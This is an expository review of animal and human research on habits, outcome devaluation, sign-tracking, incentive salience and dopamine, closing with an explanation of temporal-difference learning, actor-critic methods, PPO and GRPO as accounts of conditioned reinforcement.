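Having a choice doesn't always keep behaviour goal-directed. Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020), in *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, let 20 rats choose between saccharin-sweetened water and a cocaine injection. The rats chose saccharin on almost three quarters of trials. The experimenters then devalued the saccharin for half of the rats, first by letting them drink their fill and later by making them sick, which cut their intake from about 27 millilitres to 4. In extinction, these rats still favoured the saccharin lever over the cocaine lever as much as the other rats did. The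 experimenters suggest that when one option is clearly better, an animal can settle into choosing it without comparing the two each time.

### Tasting the food again

Bernard Balleine showed in 1992 that rats learn a food is worth less to them when they are full by eating it in that state. *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) describes how he trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and then tested them in extinction when they were full. The rats pressed less only if they had already had a chance to eat the pellets when full.

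Likewise, rats that had learned to press for a new food when full did not press more when hungry, unless they had already eaten that food when hungry. Dickinson and Balleine call this process incentive learning, in which an animal learns what a food is worth in a particular state of need by eating it in that state. Its goal-directed actions then reflect that value.

An experiment on thirst by Lopez and Paredes-Olay contradicts Hull's idea that a need energizes behaviour directly. They taught 28 rats to press for a sweet drink when the rats weren't thirsty, then made half of them thirsty for a test in extinction. Thirst increased pressing only in rats that had previously had the drink when thirsty. When presses produced the drink again, the other thirsty rats pressed just as hard, so the drink was equally rewarding to them, but they hadn't known in advance how good it would be.

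In a second experiment, rats had two levers that produced different drinks. They had tasted only one of the drinks when thirsty, and when thirsty again, they favoured the lever for that drink. General excitement would have affected both levers equally, so the rats must have known which drink each lever produced.

Incentive learning also complicates the overtraining result. In experiments published in 1995, hungry rats pressed for pellets, ate some of the pellets when full, and then were tested in extinction. After moderate training, full rats that had already eaten the pellets when full pressed less. After longer training they didn't, which looks like habit. But in a second experiment, the difference depended on how many pellets the rats had eaten when hungry, not on how much they had pressed. When the experimenters let overtrained rats eat more pellets when full, their pressing fell too.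 These rats seem to have needed more evidence that the pellets had lost value. This may not explain Adams's result, because he used illness to devalue the food, but it shows that an overtrained rat can look habitual when it is still working for a goal.

Rescorla raised a different difficulty in the early 1990s, when his rats performed an action less after its food had been paired with illness just once, even though they hadn't tasted the food again. Balleine and colleagues attribute this to the apparatus. In their own earlier experiments, a rat that had pressed the lever still had to push open a panel to reach the food. Rescorla's boxes had no panel, so the lever press or chain pull came right before the food. When Balleine's team removed their panel, a change in hunger affected lever pressing directly.

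They think classical conditioning strongly influences the last step before food, so a change in the food's value affects that step at once. Earlier steps depend on what the animal has learned about the food by tasting it. If they are right, a fall in pressing isn't always clear evidence of goal-directed control either, because a rat might avoid the last step before a disgusting food without reasoning about what pressing produces.

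### Habits in people

Experimenters have found it surprisingly hard to create habits in people in the laboratory. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to succeed in 2009. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, each signalled by its own abstract picture, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the 16 people who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, but the 15 who had trained for three days kept pressing.

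In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) report five failures to find such an effect of training. In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists, practising each response either 2 or 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other, and the amount of practice made no significant difference.

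The second experiment used loud noises and up to 96 practice trials for each response. People again mostly stopped responding when they no longer needed to, and those with the most practice were no less flexible than those with the least. In the third, people pressed keys in response to pictures to earn coins, practicing with some pictures 32 times and others 160 times. They then had to withhold their responses to pictures whose coins would now lose them points. They didn't mistakenly respond more often to the pictures they had practiced more. The other two experiments were failed attempts to replicate Tricomi's finding.

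These failures matter for psychiatry because people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding after devaluation, and researchers had suggested that these patients form habits too easily. If practice doesn't make healthy people keep responding after devaluation, the tests may not be measuring habit strength. De Wit and colleagues think the patients' responses more likely reflect weak goal-directed control.

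Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of longer training. Most participants, with either short or long training, barely changed their pressing after eating their fill of a snack. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits within a day, so more training would add little.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants received their winnings after the experiment, so someone who was full could reasonably collect more food for later. An earlier experiment by Eder and Dignath shows that being able to save winnings for later can affect the results. Signals for a particular lemonade made people work harder for it. After the experimenters made the lemonade taste bad, the signals no longer had this effect on people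 who had to drink their winnings after each block. For people who could take the bottles away, the effect disappeared at first but returned in the second half of the test.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, which were worth the same amount of money. Of their 107 students, 55 trained for two blocks on one day and 52 for twelve blocks over three days. The students then read a message saying that gold would now cost them money, and both groups pressed for it much less. A statistical analysis put 71 students in a group that adjusted strongly, and most of the others adjusted somewhat. The strong adjusters included 77% of the students with long training but only 56% of those with short training, the opposite of what we would expect if practice had made the students more habitual.

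Students who still rated gold more highly changed their pressing less (a correlation of 0.32). When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's teams, they found the same pattern for the snacks, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are small, so incomplete devaluation may explain only part of the continued pressing. A message about losing money may also make people think about outcomes more than a full stomach does. But the results make it doubtful that most people in the snack experiments had formed a habit in one day.

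Experiments that put people under time pressure have given better evidence of habits. Robert Hardwick and colleagues taught people four responses to four stimuli, in either one session or four days of practice, and then changed the correct response for two of the stimuli. People with more practice were more likely to make the old response by mistake, but only when they had very little time to prepare. In experiments by David Luque and colleagues, people were slower to respond correctly when an outcome had lost its value. This delay grew with training, but again only under time pressure.

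Practice seems to create habits in people, which they can usually override if they have time to think. Hardwick's participants were trying to make the new response, so their mistakes are a particularly clear case of behaviour that doesn't reflect what someone wants.

In de Wit and colleagues' coin experiment, people were also under time pressure, but they had a full second to respond and needed only to withhold a response. Du and Haith proposed in 2025 that choosing and preparing a movement becomes habitual more readily than starting one. If so, a test that requires people to replace an old response with a new one should reveal habits better than one that requires them to do nothing.

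Training may also produce habits more readily outside the laboratory. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a smartphone app that people could open whenever they liked to win rewards. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, as Adams had found with rats.

### Finding positive evidence of a habit

An animal may seem insensitive to devaluation for reasons other than habit. It may still like the food, not know that the food's value has changed, be confused, or have impaired goal-directed control. The experiment may also be too small to detect a real change in behavior. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, therefore argue that insensitivity to devaluation isn't enough to identify a habit.

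Different tests of whether an action is goal-directed or habitual can give conflicting results. In the 2017 experiments by Vandaele and colleagues, rats waited for a lever to enter the box and then pressed it five times for sugar water or a food pellet. Rats trained with pellets pressed less when they were full of pellets. But they pressed as much as before when the experimenters gave them free pellets between trials or made pellets sickening. By the usual definitions, their pressing was goal-directed on the first test and habitual on the other two.

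Rats trained to press a lever for sugar water quickly became insensitive to devaluation by satiety if the lever came and went, but remained sensitive to it if the lever was always there. The arrival of the lever may have become a signal that triggered pressing, which would be evidence of the stimulus-response link that defines a habit.

Turner and Balleine tested for such links directly. They trained 20 rats with two combinations of light and sound, one signalling that the left lever produced sugar pellets and the other that the right lever did. After six sessions, they made half the rats averse to the pellets. In extinction, the averse rats pressed about as much as the others. All the rats still mostly pressed the correct lever for each signal, so they weren't confused. The averse rats pressed less when pellets were available again, which confirms that they disliked the pellets.

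With ten rats in each group, the first experiment could still have missed a small effect of devaluation. The second, with 23 rats, is more convincing. It was the same except that one signal led to pellets on only half of its presentations in the last three training sessions. Devaluation then reduced pressing during this unreliable signal but not during the reliable one. Both levers had produced the same pellets, so the rats can't have kept pressing during the reliable signal because devaluation had failed or because they didn't know what the pellets were now worth.

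The result also suggests that a response can return to goal-directed control when its reward becomes less predictable. However, Turner and Balleine didn't check whether the response had become a habit before they made the signal unreliable.

Steinfeld and Bouton provide more direct evidence of such a return. They gave rats moderate lever training in one box and then much more in another. After devaluation, the rats kept pressing in the second box but pressed less in the first, and also in a third box where they had never been trained to press. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes habits as behaviours that animals perform without the goal in mind. The rats evidently still knew what pressing produced, and they used that knowledge again outside the box where pressing had become automatic.

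## Sign-tracking and incentive salience

Habits form when an animal repeats a response that has brought it rewards, but animals also do useless things that were never rewarded, sometimes losing food as a result. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, saw this when they tried to teach a raccoon to put money in a piggy bank. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes how the raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin for food but had trouble letting go when it also had to drop the coin into a metal box. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it. Once it had to deposit two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together, and this got worse over time although it earned the raccoon nothing.

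Pigs did something similar. They had to carry large wooden coins to a bank, usually four or five for each helping of food. After weeks or months, they began to drop the coins on the way, root at them and toss them in the air. The Brelands thought the pigs might not be hungry enough, but making them hungrier didn't help. In the end a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins two metres and didn't get enough to eat.

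The raccoon looks a lot like Mill's miser, but raccoons also rub and wash their food, which may help them shell crayfish. Pigs, similarly, root for food in the ground. The Brelands concluded that learned behaviour tends to drift towards a species' instinctive ways of getting food, which they called instinctive drift. Classical conditioning can explain why the animals directed these behaviours at the coins. A coin regularly came before food, so the animal began to treat it rather like food, and a hungrier animal would do so more. However, the Brelands' examples are trainers' observations rather than controlled experiments, so they can't rule out other explanations.

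### Pigeons that peck for nothing

Controlled experiments began in 1968, when Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a key for a few seconds and then gave pigeons grain, whether or not the birds had pecked. Lewon and Domjan (2026) report in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Brown and Jenkins called this autoshaping because the pecking developed without the usual shaping, in which experimenters reward closer and closer approximations to a peck.

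A bird made its first peck more readily when the light preceded grain than when it followed grain or was unrelated to it. Grain that happened to follow a peck might have reinforced later pecking, but it can't explain the first peck. The form of the response also depends on the reward. In a later experiment, rats licked and gnawed a lever that came before food, but mostly sniffed and pawed at one that came before rewarding brain stimulation.

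In 1969 David and Harriet Williams trained pigeons with a key that lit up for six seconds before grain arrived. If a pigeon pecked the key, it got no grain on that trial. All ten pigeons trained under this rule from the start began to peck, and nine kept pecking. Other pigeons, which had previously got grain for pecking, pecked only slightly less under the new rule and continued for more than 1,000 trials. Psychologists call this result negative automaintenance.

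The pigeons' pecking is hard to explain by its consequences alone, because a peck's only effect on the food was to cancel it. Classical conditioning explains the pecking more easily. Whenever a pigeon did not peck, grain followed the light, and this pairing kept the light attractive enough to draw more pecks.

The instrumental explanation could still hold if the light going off had become a conditioned reinforcer for pecking. A peck turned off the light, and on trials without pecks the light went off just as grain arrived. In one experiment that supported this idea, only five of 12 pigeons pecked under the Williamses' rule, and three of the four tested further stopped when a peck no longer turned off the light at once. But Schwartz, in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, found that pigeons still pecked on 50% to 66% of trials when pecks cancelled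 the grain without turning off the light.

Pigeons do take some account of the food they lose by pecking. *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* compared a red key, on which pecks cancelled grain, with a white key, on which pecks had no effect on grain delivery. The birds were sensitive to the difference but still pecked the red key. When other keys are available, pigeons can also redirect their pecks to one that doesn't cancel the grain.

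Federico Sanabria and colleagues later found much less persistent pecking than the Williamses had. Their procedure was slightly different, but Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, suggest that the pigeons may have differed too. In their computer model, one system plans ahead and another is drawn to things associated with reward. The model reproduced the Williamses' results when the second system had more weight, and Sanabria's when the planning system did. Because Lesaint and colleagues adjusted the weights by hand to fit each study, this shows only that individual differences could explain the conflict.

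In the Williamses' experiment, pigeons pecked a light even though each peck turned it off and lost them grain, so they weren't giving up food to see more of the light. A cue can draw an animal towards it even when approaching gets the animal nothing it wants, including more of the cue.

### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

Individual differences are easier to see in rats. When a lever slides into the cage for a few seconds before food drops into a tray, some rats go to the lever and sniff, nibble or bite it. Psychologists call them sign-trackers. Other rats, called goal-trackers, go to the tray and wait there, and still others alternate between the lever and the tray.

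Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, studied two lines of rats bred for high or low activity in a new place. The active line consistently became sign-trackers and the other line goal-trackers. Both learned at about the same rate, so the lever seems to have predicted food equally well for both. Later, the rats could poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, without food. Both lines poked more than control rats, for which the lever and food had been unrelated, but the difference was larger for the sign-trackers (p = 0.04). The lever was therefore a conditioned reinforcer for both lines, and a stronger one for the sign-trackers.

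The difference was sharper in *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience*, where the lever came before alcohol and reinforced a new response in sign-trackers but not in goal-trackers. Some rats that started as goal-trackers became sign-trackers over 24 sessions, and the lever then reinforced their behaviour about as well as it did that of the original sign-trackers. So a cue that is at first only a signal may become a reinforcer after long training.

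Flagel and colleagues also measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens over six days of training. In sign-trackers, the lever triggered more and more dopamine, while the food triggered less. In goal-trackers, the food continued to trigger dopamine and the response to the lever didn't reliably grow. There were only five rats from each line, but 11 ordinary rats showed the same two patterns.

To test whether dopamine was necessary, the researchers gave rats flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, during seven training sessions. It suppressed approach to both the lever and the tray. In an eighth session without the drug, the goal-trackers went to the tray as much as rats that had never received it, so they had learned despite the drug. The sign-trackers still didn't approach the lever.

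A more precise experiment from Sara Morrison's laboratory, published in 2025, supports this. According to Neuroscience News' *How Dopamine Shapes Risky Reward Behaviors*, the researchers used light to switch off rats' dopamine neurons just as the reward arrived. This prevented the rats from learning to sign-track but did not affect goal-tracking. Extra dopamine at that moment didn't help rats learn to sign-track faster, but when the researchers took the extra dopamine away, the rats stopped improving for a few days.

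Dopamine may still matter for goal-tracking. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* cites an experiment in which it did. The paper proposes that one type of dopamine receptor is needed to learn that the cue predicts food, while another helps make the cue attractive.

### Wanting without liking

"Incentive salience", or "wanting", is Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's term for the attraction that a cue holds for a sign-tracker. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), they argued that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive, but isn't responsible for the pleasure of a reward or for learning what predicts it.

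*Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) describes mice that can't make dopamine and will starve surrounded by tasty food unless they receive a daily drug that replaces it. The mice readily climb the walls of their cages, so they aren't too weak to move. When someone helps them to eat, they eat normal amounts and still prefer sugar to less tasty food, so they seem to like food without wanting it.

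Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after a sweet taste, and gape after a nasty one. Changing a rat's dopamine changes how readily the rat approaches a cue, but not these reactions to the reward.

The quotation marks around "wanting" distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which usually involves having a goal in mind. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that incentive salience needn't be conscious or have a goal. A smoker may therefore "want" a cigarette on seeing an ashtray while sincerely wanting to quit.

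Berridge and Robinson built a theory of addiction on the distinction between wanting and liking. They think repeated drug use sensitizes the dopamine system, so that it reacts more and more strongly to drugs and drug cues, even if the drug becomes no more pleasant. Because the change lasts, a cue can still trigger craving long after withdrawal is over. Their paper *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* adds that wanting depends on large and robust brain systems, whereas the systems behind liking are smaller and more fragile.

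Incentive salience offers a mechanism for addiction, one of Allport's examples of functional autonomy, since an addict's craving can outlast the pleasure that started it. But the craving may still depend on cues and on a changed dopamine system, and it needn't reflect anything the addict values.

Studies of sign-trackers partly support the theory. According to Heck and colleagues, sign-trackers are more likely than goal-trackers to give themselves drugs, to prefer drugs to food, and to relapse when they meet a cue that used to accompany the drug. But goal-trackers relapse more than sign-trackers in response to signals that a drug is available, and after intermittent access to cocaine the two types behave much the same.

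### A cue for disgusting salt

If a cue's attraction depends on the state of the brain when the animal meets it, a change of state should change the attraction at once. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with a cue that rats had every reason to hate. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson.)

In an experiment with 12 rats, a lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a solution about three times as salty as seawater flowed through a tube into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before sugar water. Nothing followed a third lever. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

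After at least 50 pairings with each solution, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produced a strong appetite for salt overnight, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the levers came out as usual, but no liquid followed. The rats went to the salt lever within seconds of its first appearance and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over ten times more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the drugs hadn't just made them more active.

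The rats had not yet tasted the salt solution in their new state. When they later did, they showed far more signs of liking it than before, but the lever did not become more attractive. After several days with normal salt levels, the rats partly went back to avoiding the lever, again without having tasted the strong solution since the test day.

This result contradicts any theory in which a cue simply carries a stored value learned from experience. Every pairing had been unpleasant for these rats, so the salt lever's stored value would have been negative, and it could have changed only through new experience of what followed the lever. The rats should therefore have avoided the lever when it first appeared in the salt-deprived state, and approached it only after tasting the salt and finding it good. A separate value for the salt-deprived state wouldn't explain the result either, because the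 rats had never experienced that state and so couldn't have learned one.

The rats must instead have remembered something about the lever other than how bad it was, most likely that it meant a salty taste. In their new state, that memory made the lever attractive. Robinson and Berridge express the change with a formula:

attraction of the cue = (r + log κ) + γV

Here r is the learned value, κ (kappa) represents the animal's present state, V is the value of what comes later, and γ discounts that value for delay. When the rat is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If r is −2, nothing comes later, and salt deprivation raises κ to 100, the natural logarithm of κ is about 4.6 and the cue's attraction becomes +2.6.

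The cue's value and the animal's drive have to be added. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* describes sign-tracking as their product, much as Hull multiplied habit by drive. But if the salt lever's value is −2, multiplying it by a larger positive drive would only make the lever more repellent.

Even so, the formula doesn't explain why only the salt lever became attractive. If κ rose for every cue, the lever that predicted nothing should also have become attractive. κ must therefore apply to salt in particular, and the rat's memory of the taste connects salt with the right lever. The formula describes the size of the change but doesn't include this memory.

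A critic could also say that the rats were planning. A rat that knows the lever predicts salt, and has evolved to value salt when it lacks it, could infer that the lever now signals something good. Robinson and Berridge reply that rats in other experiments did not make this kind of inference. Salt-deprived rats did not favour an action that had produced salt until they had tasted salt in that state, just as Balleine's rats had to eat pellets when full before they pressed less for them. Rats seem to need no such experience to respond to a cue's new value. In other studies, though, salt deprivation did make rats press a lever paired with salt, perhaps because the lever was also a cue.

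### Problems for the theory

The salt lever attracted the rats because they needed salt, and it lost much of its attraction when they no longer did. This is almost the opposite of a means becoming an end. The researchers didn't test whether the rats would learn something new to make the lever appear, so the result is about attraction, not conditioned reinforcement.

There is evidence that a cue can keep working as a reinforcer after its food has become disgusting, and Rigoli takes this to mean that the cue has a value of its own. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the animal works out a cue's attraction afresh each time, because the attraction should then fall when the food becomes disgusting. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* found that sign-tracking persisted after devaluation, although according to *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration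 on a computational model of sign-tracking* a later study disputed this. Perhaps a cue has both a stored value and an attraction that depends on the animal's present needs. An urgent new need could then outweigh a bad memory, and a cue could keep some of its old value after its food had become disgusting.

When food follows a lever only half the time, at random, rats approach and handle the lever more than when food always follows, and sign-trackers release more dopamine. Heck and colleagues point out that incentive salience theory would predict the reverse, since a less reliable cue should take on less of the food's value. Animals also don't seem to find uncertainty attractive, because they almost never choose an uncertain reward over a certain one. Heck and colleagues suggest that an unreliable cue acts as a challenge, which mobilizes effort through stress hormones and indirectly raises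 dopamine. It may also lead animals to explore, which in nature could help them find out what the cue depends on.

The main rival theory holds that dopamine signals prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. This explains why sign-trackers' dopamine response moves from the food to the lever as they learn, and why random rewards, which the animal can never fully predict, keep dopamine high. But goal-trackers learn that the lever predicts food without the same shift in dopamine. By 2026, several researchers had combined the two theories, proposing that prediction errors make cues attractive to sign-trackers, while goal-trackers rely more on knowing which events follow which.

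### Sign-tracking in people

Researchers have only recently started to look for sign-trackers among people. In some studies, the cue and the place where the reward arrives are physical objects that participants can handle. More often, participants see a picture on a screen, followed by an image of money in a different place, and the researchers record where they look while they wait for the money. Some people look longer at the picture than at the place where the money will appear.

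Several studies have linked sign-tracking in people to impulsiveness, as in rats, but others haven't, and many of the negative results are in unpublished dissertations. Researchers also disagree about how to classify people, and many participants fit neither type. When one team repeated an eye-movement measure after four months, it was reliable for sign-tracking but not for goal-tracking. Heck and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say that people fall into stable types.

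The evidence that cues for reward capture people's attention is much better. In a typical experiment, participants search a screen for a diamond among circles and earn points for responding quickly and correctly. The colour of one circle shows whether the trial is worth, for example, 500 points or 10. Participants do best if they ignore it, but the colour for 500 points draws their eyes more than the colour for 10 and slows them down more. Like the Williamses' pigeons, they lose reward because a signal for it attracts them. But looking at a coloured circle for a moment is very weak evidence of wanting it, and these experiments don't test whether people would work to see one.

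## Value functions as a formal account of conditioned reinforcement

Theories in which a cue carries a stored value explain a good deal about conditioned reinforcers, although the salt lever is a problem for them. Most of these theories come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Conditioning experiments inspired many of the field's methods, and the field gives exact rules for how a light that used to precede food can strengthen a lever press.

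### States, rewards and values

The learner, or agent, can be a program, a robot or a simulated rat. At each step it is in some state, such as "light on". It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy that brings the most reward in the long run.

Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor, γ, sets how much less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, the same reward one step later counts as 0.9, and two steps later as 0.81. The value of a state is the total the agent can expect from there on:

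V(state) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the one after that, and so on. A state can therefore have a high value without any reward of its own. In Rigoli's example, opening the fridge has a value of nine because it gives a 0.9 chance of chocolate worth ten.

The designer specifies the rewards, but the agent has to estimate the values from experience. Temporal-difference learning adjusts these estimates at each step, so the agent doesn't have to wait until the end of each trial to add up the rewards and adjust every estimate. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the method in the 1980s. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes it as an extension of the Rescorla–Wagner rule to events in real time.

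### How a light can reinforce a tone

When the agent moves from one state to the next, it computes an error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

It then multiplies this error by a fraction, the learning rate, and adds the result to the value of the state it has just left. The error is positive when things turn out better than the old estimate implied.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule compares a cue's value only with the reward that follows. The temporal-difference rule adds the discounted value of the next state to that reward, so a rise in value has the same effect on learning as a reward does. If an agent moves without a reward from a state worth 0 to a state worth 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the error is 0.9. A reward of 0.9 followed by a state worth 0 would produce the same error.

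Suppose a tone comes on, then a light, then food with a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the values of the tone and the light start at zero. On each trial, the agent updates the tone's value when the light appears and the light's value when the food arrives.

| Trial | Error when light appears | New value of tone | Error when food is due | New value of light |
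|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| First without food | 0 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Second without food | −0.45 | 0.675 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

On the first trial the tone gains no value, because the light still has no value when it appears. On the second, the light is worth 0.5 and the tone starts to gain value from it. The rule explains second-order conditioning in the same way, though there the tone comes before the light but never before food.

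The stimuli lose value in the same order. The first trial without food halves the light's value but leaves the tone's at 0.9, because the light still had its full value when it followed the tone. The tone begins to lose value only on the next trial.

### The actor and the critic

So far the agent has only learned to predict. To explain lever pressing, the theory has to connect the prediction error to action. An actor–critic method does this with a critic, which estimates values, and an actor, which holds the policy. The same error trains both. It moves the critic's estimate closer to what happened, and it makes the actor's latest action more likely if the error was positive or less likely if it was negative.

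A simulated rat presses a new lever half the time. Being at the lever has no value to it yet, but a press turns on a light with a value of 1, so the error is 0.9. With a standard learning rule and a learning rate of 0.5, this one press raises the probability of pressing from 50% to about 56%. The simulated rat has learned a new response for a conditioned reinforcer, as real rats do.

The light eventually stops reinforcing lever presses because no food follows it. The light loses value each time it appears, while the situation at the lever gains value because the light follows it. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the agent presses on every trial, the prediction error is 0.9 on the first press, 0.33 on the fifth and zero on the tenth. Later errors are negative and discourage pressing. Rats have kept working for a food cue through three half-hour sessions without food, so a model of them would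 probably need a much lower learning rate.

The distinction between actor and critic also separates conditioned reinforcement from habit. A lever press that continues because the actor has learned it is a habit, and it may continue for a while even if the light has lost its value. If the light can still reinforce a new response, it must have kept some value in the critic.

### Training neural networks with and without a critic

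In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks represent the policy, the values or both. Deep Q-learning, which DeepMind used to train programs to play Atari games, has no separate actor. The network estimates the value of each action, and the program normally takes the action with the highest estimate. DeepMind's AlphaZero used value estimates to judge positions while it searched for a move in chess or Go. In these systems, values continue to guide behaviour after training.

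Other methods need the critic only during training. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI introduced in 2017, usually trains a critic alongside the policy. OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with rewards from a model of human preferences. After training, the language model can produce text without the critic.

A critic's estimates can reinforce part of an answer. For example, when a language model is solving a mathematics problem, the critic's estimate of success might rise from 0.3 to 0.8 after a useful line of algebra. That rise can reinforce the line, much as a signal for food reinforces a lever press.

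Some methods for training language models leave out the critic. In group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below it. The method rescales these differences and, in its basic version, gives every word in an answer the same credit. Training can still make a useful step more common, because the step tends to occur in correct answers, but the method does not assign a value to the step itself. A network can therefore learn useful intermediate steps without anything that corresponds to a conditioned reinforcer.

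### Dopamine and the error

The best-known evidence that animals learn in this way comes from recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes a task in which a small light came on and a monkey had to touch a lever to get fruit juice. At first, most neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment the juice was due.

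The errors in the worked example follow the same course. At first the only error comes with the food. After training, the light fully predicts the food, so the error comes instead with the tone, which nothing predicts. If the food does not come, the error is −1. In another experiment, Schultz's laboratory added a signal that came on one second before the original one, and the neurons' response moved to the earlier signal.

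Between 55% and 80% of the neurons responded this way. They reacted similarly to juice and pieces of apple, but did not fire such bursts for a puff of air to the hand or salt water in the mouth. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals*, neurons' responses in a later task with several steps matched both the size and timing of the predicted error.

Unlike these recordings, later experiments show that dopamine causes learning. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the food. Dudhabhate and Costa report that when Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in this situation, the rats did learn about the new cue. Other researchers inhibited the neurons, which had the effect of a disappointing outcome.

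### Problems with the dopamine theory

The match between dopamine and the temporal-difference error has been replicated many times, but it has exceptions. The activity of many dopamine neurons, especially those that project outside the nucleus accumbens, doesn't match the error. Even in the nucleus accumbens, dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects, when the error should be zero. A temporal-difference model can reproduce these ramps if it assumes that value rises more and more steeply near the goal. Such adjustments may be correct, but they make the theory harder to refute.

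The timing of learning is a more serious problem. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Dennis Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave thirsty mice a quarter-second tone followed by sugar water. One group of 19 mice had 50 trials a day, about a minute apart, and another 19 had six a day, ten minutes apart. The first group needed an average of 94 trials before they licked in response to the tone, and the second needed about nine. Both groups took roughly the same total time to learn, so the first group's extra trials did not speed up learning.

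The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, emerging after about 36 trials in the mice with short waits and about four in those with long waits. When shocks replaced the sugar water, tripling the time between shocks cut the number of pairings needed to a third.

In a standard temporal-difference model, the modeller chooses the learning rate, and nothing in the theory makes it ten times larger when rewards are ten times further apart. A modeller could add such a rule and keep the prediction error. Burke and colleagues instead favour a model in which each reward prompts the animal to learn which cues tended to come before it. Their model has the advantage of explaining the effect of spacing without an added rule.

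Researchers still disagree about whether animals learn by predicting rewards from cues or by looking back from rewards to the cues that came before them. One test is to give extra rewards that don't follow the original cue, which weakens the animal's response to that cue. Qian and colleagues found that the response weakened more when the extra rewards came without warning than when a different cue preceded them, and took this as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly equivalent. If so, a reward that follows the second cue still supports the general association between cues and rewards, so the response to the original cue weakens less.

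Both accounts allow for conditioned reinforcement, because on either one a cue can come to trigger dopamine release, which might reinforce whatever the animal did to produce the cue. But if the backward-looking account is right, the brain may not be computing the value function that reinforcement learning describes.

### Stored values and planning

Temporal-difference learning is model-free, meaning the agent doesn't use knowledge of what leads to what. A model-based agent uses such knowledge to plan.

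Suppose that a left turn in a maze leads to a junction with two boxes, one worth 4 and one empty, and a right turn leads to a junction with boxes worth 2 and 3. After enough practice, model-based and model-free agents both turn left and go to the box worth 4. The experimenter then puts each agent directly into that box, where it finds that the reward has fallen to 1. The model-based agent can work out that the best box is now the one worth 3, so it turns right on its next run. The model-free agent still has a stored value of 4 for turning left, so it turns left again. It has to run the maze once to correct its estimate for the second turn, and again before its estimate for the first turn starts to change.

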